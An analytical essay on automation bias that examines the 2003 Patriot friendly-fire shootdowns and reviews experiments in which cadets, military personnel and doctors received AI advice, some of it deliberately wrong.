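A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In 2003 the batteries were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew are then supposed to use what they know from other sources to judge whether the classification makes sense.

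In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the engagement sequence.

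Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant for use at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works in lower airspace that it may share with thousands of friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. The Army reversed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

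### The Tornado: one minute and no reply

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that the missile was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. The system queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply, and the crew fired, having complied with their rules for self-defence.

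The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available around the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and limited to the known threat from Iraq. The IFF query was also a poor check on the classification, because the lack of a reply was already one of the computer's criteria. An independent check had to come from elsewhere, such as the battalion headquarters, which could see more of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

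The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without setting off a warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying with a broken IFF, but the airmen could not follow them because they did not know about the fault. The board also criticised the battery's lack of codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. This may have mattered less than the board suggested, since a transponder without power would presumably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

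Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and to recognise generic threats rather than false alarms. If a real missile had been coming, waiting could have killed the crew. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

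### The F/A-18: an order with two meanings

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the computers could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. This safeguard failed within two weeks. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Radar interference had produced the false track. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.

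The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on an F/A-18 instead. The Register names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly.

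Automation bias explains this case less well than the Tornado's. The director took a false track seriously, but he had not decided to fire on it. He lost the chance to decide because he misunderstood what his order would do. An Army board of inquiry still recommended that a general reprimand him for not aborting the missile after launch, because it believed the available evidence was enough to justify aborting it. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

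### Hawley's argument about training

Hawley thinks Patriot's use in 1991 made the Army overconfident in the system. The Army then reduced crews' training and assigned less experienced operators, even though automation calls for more training, as Bainbridge had argued. Operators must understand how the software reaches its classifications to know when to overrule it. Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that a poorly trained crew turns a system that people are supposed to supervise into "a de facto fully automated system".

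In 2004, Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the shootdowns. The Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was worried about crews' lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, who led the work, had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls a member of the Army's investigating team telling him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

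Hawley published his essay as his personal view. It tells a story in which events proved him right, and it does not compare crews who had different training. But official findings support his central claim about training. The British board reached the same conclusion about trust, and the Army's board criticised training for relying on "rote drills". These findings are the closest thing to an official reply to Hawley. He and the Army's board disagree mainly over blame, since the board wanted to reprimand an officer whom he considered a product of the system.

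The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control. But the crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire, and more control would not have helped them much without a better picture of the airspace.

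The board's figures also show why a low error rate can mislead a crew. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But batteries fired on nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of their targets were friendly. Even if the system hardly ever mistakes an aircraft for a missile, a target it labels a missile may have a substantial chance of being an aircraft, because there are so many more aircraft in the sky. *Machine Failing* gives a higher share, three in twelve, but this includes an incident in which a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the battery.

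### What the investigators could and could not establish

Fogarty could correct the crew's memories because the Vincennes had recorded what its radar measured and which buttons many operators pressed. But analysts could not extract data from the display system that Rogers and his closest advisers used, so nobody could determine what they had viewed on their consoles. Crist's finding that the anti-air warfare officer never checked the altitude therefore depends on testimony. So does much of the evidence that the F-14's code appeared, since the main computers had no record of it for Flight 655. Fogarty also lacked the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, which the United States had requested from Iran. He could say only that the pilot had "probably" not been listening for the warnings.

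The British board had access to the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder, and statements from British and American witnesses. Its evidence was weakest on the IFF. Ground crew had checked the system successfully before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had logged no fault, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during its mission. It ruled out external damage and navigator error, and inferred that the power supply had failed. Its finding about the classification criteria was firmer, because people had written those criteria and the board could compare them with the aircraft's descent.

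The Defense Science Board was less sure about the Patriot incidents as a group, writing that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It did find that the main IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot check which data were missing or how it reached its conclusions.

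### What changed, and how well it worked

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and an IFF unit that would follow the selected aircraft. Crowe added that the screen might also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Both changes addressed mistakes the inquiry had traced. Fogarty also wanted exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners close to simulated attackers. Earlier Aegis tests had been much easier. According to *Machine Failing*, the General Accounting Office found that crews could predict the direction, timing and type of threats. The US Department of Defense report ends with recommendations, so it has no evidence that any of the changes worked.

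In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. With either measure, the Tornado's crew might have learned of the fault in time to follow the procedures for a broken IFF.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own judgement, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign, but no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came either, so the rule was never tested in the situation where it would be most dangerous. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask for permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The rule was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

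The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and began teaching operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In later tests of Patriot software, crews kept making errors like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from the script and they faced something they had not trained for.

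## Experiments with cadets and soldiers given AI targeting advice

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns established that two crews had relied on false computer reports, but could not tell how common such reliance is, because an inquiry begins only after a mistake. In an experiment, researchers can decide how often the advice is wrong and count how often people follow it. Several groups have now done this, or something close to it, with cadets, soldiers and senior officers. Most found them more sceptical of AI than the literature on automation bias suggests. Researchers disagree about how useful that scepticism would be in a real command post.

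### Nine thousand adults and a friend-or-foe task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment run in 2022 with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, judging by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They first practised five times without a time limit and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see the features only partly. In the last five rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

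After each first answer, most participants received advice and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers created eight conditions by varying three things: whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, the control, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

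Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores had a predicted switching rate of 20%. The predicted rate peaked at 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are better judges of when to use it.

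The switching rate alone is weak evidence for this, because it counts changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A figure in the appendix gives stronger evidence. Among participants who did badly during practice, about half of the switches prompted by an AI were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions perfectly.

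Horowitz and Kahn's next experiment suggested that military personnel do have reason to do this task differently from civilians. The two researchers had earlier argued the opposite to defend their use of civilians.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. To see whether people were following bad advice, the researchers looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

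| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which they followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each person had five easier rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of all rounds, which gives almost exactly 516 such rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Including the rounds with right advice roughly halves the rate, because nobody could follow wrong advice in them.

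The predicted rates come from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted to 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong. They are higher because they exclude rounds in which the advice was right, and they are closer to what a commander would want to know, which is how often people follow the AI when it is wrong. The predicted rate was about one in twelve for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and nearly one in five for civilians.

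The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If the AI was correct in about half the rounds, then 229 and 718 rejections would mean that both groups turned down correct advice about nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the participant's first answer was already correct and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but this may only reflect how they counted.

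The near-identical rates of 44.4% and 45.1% could also hide a real difference. The cadets were much better at the task than the civilians, who scored 52% during practice, barely better than guessing. More of the cadets' first answers were probably right, which would have raised their count of "rejections" even if they accepted corrections more readily than the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

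### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives this explanation little support. Participants' background in AI, trust in AI and practice scores did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, but being at West Point did predict it, even after the researchers adjusted for those factors, age and sex.

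Something else about the cadets may therefore explain the difference. West Point selects its students, and the civilians came from nine countries, which the model did not adjust for. The surveys were also three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues accept that part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI reflects the spread of AI tools since 2022. Participation was also voluntary. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a very small amount of course credit, and 45% completed the survey.

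The cadets and civilians had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, so stated trust again predicted reliance poorly.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as fully tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of calibrated trust, and the habit is sensible because tested systems are usually more reliable. In this experiment, however, the researchers assigned the descriptions independently of whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets responded to a claim about testing, which any manufacturer could make, and the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed that it was false.

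The researchers also measured only commission errors. They could not measure omission errors because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

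Deciding whether to bomb a building is very different from identifying an aircraft. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler came closer to that decision in *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the basic design, in which participants assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts.

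In Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". A reader of that blog who had gone through the paper reported that the detailed version listed three points of source data for each strike, and that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

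The participants' preference for human intelligence fits the usual definition of algorithm aversion, but whether they were wrong depends on which source is more accurate. An officer who is unsure about a new system also has good reason to be most careful when a mistake would kill many civilians.

The effect of the extra information is also ambiguous. The researchers say that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But if the gap closed because participants approved more of the AI's targets, this was an improvement only if the additional targets were right. Romeo and Conti's review gives reason to doubt this, and researchers have studied the same question with doctors. Another reader of Schneier's blog asked how an analyst who sees some of a system's inputs can tell whether it is withholding others. Source data that the system has selected may help an officer spot an obvious mistake,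 but they are not an independent check.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Civilian harm also had the largest effect on trust in a survey of American officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary versions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. The versions' features varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature changed trust, a method called conjoint design.

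The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the lowest level. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. Use of the technology by China or Russia made no clear difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is.

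Lushenko concludes that officers do not defer to machines uncritically. His results show that they have reservations, but the officers never received a recommendation they could accept or reject. The ratings may also mix two judgements. An officer who gives a low score to a technology that kills 1,000 civilians may doubt that it works as intended, or believe that it works but object to the result.

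People can also have reservations about a system and still use it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, had already warned that officers may approve systems they distrust. Similarly, American bomber crews started their engines in 1980 because of a warning that the duty officers doubted.

### When people can see for themselves

The Australian experiment most closely resembled firing a weapon. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers operate a simulated remote-controlled gun in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached friendly soldiers. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after "positive identification" of hostile intent.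 Some clips had on-screen labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The object the person was carrying mattered much more. In one set of clips it was either a rifle or a camera, and the trainees made far more mistakes when it was a camera, shooting people who posed no threat. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their figures imply that in the sharper footage the trainees were right about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle and about 29% when the person had a camera. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes, but the researchers found no sign that they did. With only 81 trainees, however, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

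Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because they had been warned that the labels could be wrong, and because people tend to trust their own eyes. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment received a similar warning and still followed the aid. But those students had to attend to several things at once, while the Australian trainees had only one thing to watch, with the label right next to it.

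Civilians in a different simulation relied on a machine much more. In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 135 undergraduates had to identify and kill enemies without harming civilians on simulated drone flights over 12 destinations. At each destination they saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each. A robot then gave its recommendation, and participants reversed their decisions when it disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

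The two experiments differ in many ways, including the participants and the form of the advice, so it is uncertain which difference explains the results. One plausible explanation is that the Australian trainees could keep looking at the person on the screen, while the students had only a memory of a few quick images. This would fit Lyell and Coiera's finding about outputs that are hard to verify, as well as the slightly more frequent changes of answer by Horowitz and Kahn's participants in the harder rounds. If this is right, scepticism in tasks with a visible answer is weak evidence of how sceptical an officer would be when judging a target from intercepted calls and location data, because that officer may have nothing to look at except the recommendation.

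### Has the fear of automation bias outrun the evidence?

Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars assume soldiers will defer to AI so often that the assumption is close to becoming conventional wisdom. He says they rarely cite evidence about targeting, and most overlook the research on algorithm aversion, which suggests that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He and his colleagues found no automation bias in their experiments, though he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. Kahn and colleagues also think militaries can adopt AI without officers accepting whatever it recommends, provided the officers have the right training.

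Others treat automation bias as an established danger. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that automation bias, short decision times and machine speed "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls unmitigated automation bias the chief risk when people and machines work together.

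Shereshevsky is right that the experiments with soldiers do not show rubber-stamping. However, a soldier who approves fewer of a machine's recommendations is not necessarily catching its errors. Suppose an officer approves 80% of the targets that human analysts propose and 70% of those that an AI proposes, but can't tell right targets from wrong ones in either group. This officer is averse to the AI but still approves 70% of its wrong targets. The comparison in *Black Box Warfare* can show that soldiers prefer one source to the other. To find out whether soldiers rely too much on either source, researchers would have to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many of these the soldiers approve.

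The study by Kahn and colleagues is the best evidence against widespread automation bias among soldiers, because its cadets did well. But it rests on 20 errors by cadets in a task where they could check the answer by looking at a picture. The evidence that aversion to machine advice is the bigger problem is even weaker, because the West Point count probably includes cases of agreement and the Israeli result doesn't show whether the rejected recommendations were right.

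A reader of Schneier's blog contrasted the Israeli experiment with reports that officers approved targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty approval were probably wrong. Even if the reports are accurate, they do not contradict the experiment, because officers who are sceptical in a survey may still approve targets quickly when their unit expects it.

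### Ten rounds compared with a full shift

None of these experiments reproduced the working conditions that critics worry about most. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each Australian trainee watched about four minutes of video. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, notes that most earlier research used only short interactions. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey didn't recreate the stress of a crisis, including anxiety and lack of sleep. A tired officer might accept more recommendations to save effort, but this can't be assumed because the findings on time pressure are mixed.

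Wrong advice was also much more common in the aircraft experiments than it would be with a system an army had decided to use. If a system is right 95% of the time, a cadet who sees ten recommendations will often see no errors. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' 8.3% may therefore be too low for officers who have used a good system for months. To test this, researchers would need to give officers hundreds of recommendations, only a few of them wrong, and measure how many errors they caught.

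Participants also faced no pressure from superiors, since they answered alone and no commander was waiting for more targets. They knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Kahn and colleagues recognise that an army's procedures might require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, but they would call this a failure of the organisation, not automation bias in the individual. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, because teaching an officer to question recommendations will achieve little if the unit's orders are to accept them, as Patriot crews were largely trained to do.

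The number of recommendations may matter more than any of this. An officer who had to review 300 targets in a ten-hour shift would have two minutes for each. Shereshevsky sees the volume itself as the greater danger, even if every target is lawful, because armies have often spared lawful targets only for lack of capacity to find and attack them all. He presents this argument as theoretical and illustrates it by comparing human analysts who find 100 targets in a year with an AI that finds 50 in a day.

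Aversion would do little to offset such an increase. Fifty targets a day is 18,250 a year. If officers approved 80% of the human analysts' 100 targets a year but only 40% of the AI's 18,250, they would still approve 7,300 targets a year instead of 80. If 5% of the approved targets in each group were wrong, officers would approve 365 wrong targets a year instead of 4.

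## Experiments with doctors given wrong AI advice

Medical cases are easier to score than officers' judgments of a suspicious building, because experimenters often don't know what was in the building, while a biopsy, a later scan or the course of the illness usually shows what the patient had. Researchers can replace some of an AI's right answers with wrong ones and count how often doctors follow the wrong ones. The participants do this kind of work for a living, and no patient is at risk because the cases are old or invented.

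### Mammograms with planted errors

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely a finding is to be cancer. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

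| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When it was right, all three groups were about equally accurate. In a hospital with a good system, beginners and experts might therefore appear about equally accurate until the system made a mistake.

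The fall in accuracy compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestions, so it includes any help the radiologists got from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. A real product that was wrong about 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in clinical use for long.

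Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms. For scans where the AI made this mistake, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. However, each experience level seems to have had only three readers.

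### A biased model and its heatmaps

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

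Clinicians then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also got a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that the prediction was based on.

The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The biased model's results with and without heatmaps differ by about two points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have helped a little or not at all.

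The heatmaps should have revealed the bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the University of Michigan, that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a coloured patch shows only which pixels influenced the model. The clinician has to work out that the patch marks bone density, that bone density is related to age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Jabbour similarly said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

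### Language models and doctors trained to use them

Wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For one group, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations, while the other group's recommendations had no errors. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

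Physicians scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Only half of the cases in the flawed-advice group had errors, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, each flawed recommendation lowered the reasoning score for its case by about 28 points.

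The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm done by flawed advice from the benefit of the advice the other group received. Even a physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would have missed that benefit. Jabbour and colleagues did find that wrong advice can be worse than none, however, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with the same result. The trial also had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much worse the physicians would have done without the course.

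Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted both kinds of error. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could change their own.

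The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 171 decisions where a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched 110 times and rejected the advice 61 times. Physicians also gave in to wrong advice in 17 of the 48 decisions where they had been right, and kept their answer in the other 31. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so copying it every time would have produced 92 errors, compared with the physicians' 128.

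Under-reliance thus hurt these physicians' performance more than over-reliance did, although the paper's title mentions only "false reliance". Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own.

### Do explanations help doctors tell right advice from wrong?

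An explanation of the AI's advice may lead doctors to accept more of it, whether right or wrong. It may instead help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Or it may make them check more, which improves decisions only if the check can reveal the error. Researchers cannot separate these effects by measuring overall accuracy, because when a system is usually right, doctors who accept more of its advice will be more accurate in all three cases.

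The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second listed the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The third was a chain of thought, in which the model wrote out its reasoning step by step. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

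| GPT-4's output | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 91–94% | 30% |

The rates are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported correct and incorrect explanations separately. They conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. It did help compared with seeing the list of five diagnoses, which may have made radiologists less likely to think of a diagnosis that was not on it. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw only a diagnosis, and they accepted right ones more often.

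The radiologists also don't seem to have judged the reasoning very closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was correct and 94.0% of the time if it contained errors. Some of the overall gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage of the chain of thought remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It was no longer significant among cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, though that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

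Chanda and colleagues found that physicians accepted every kind of advice more often when it came with citations. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, the physician switched in 76.9% of decisions if at least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer, but in 34.0% if none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, the physician gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 decisions with apparent support and in 2 of 25 without it. Chanda and colleagues also cite research that found heatmaps made radiologists defer sooner to both correct and incorrect diagnoses, and a study that found citations raised lay people's trust even when they were chosen at random.

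The physicians still had good reason to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting passage, compared with 65.8% of the others. The citations became a problem when a passage about the right disease or drug made a wrong answer look proven. However, the figures for how often physicians gave up right answers come from only 48 decisions. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them.

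Every physician in this study had to check the citations, so a lack of checking cannot explain the errors. The check was weak because CORA had chosen the passages and the physicians were told not to consult textbooks or colleagues. An independent check would have used a source CORA had not chosen, such as a guideline the physician had looked up. The extra source data in *Black Box Warfare* has the same weakness.

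Explanations may also make little difference. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap-like explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. Together, the experiments provide stronger evidence that explanations can make doctors more likely to accept AI advice than that they help doctors reject wrong advice. Whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

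### Deciding first, showing doubt and forcing a check

Asking doctors to decide before they see the advice is the easiest remedy, but it gives only partial protection. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered before seeing CORA's advice, yet when CORA was wrong, they still abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show how many more right answers physicians would have abandoned that way.

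Deciding before seeing the AI's advice may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy significantly, while suggestions that came after doctors had formed a hypothesis helped very little. But in a newer trial, according to *AI Consilium*, Everett and colleagues (2026) had doctors use AI as either a first or a second opinion, and both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. A hospital that has doctors decide first need not expect to lose all the benefit, but it should measure how often they change wrong answers as well as right ones.

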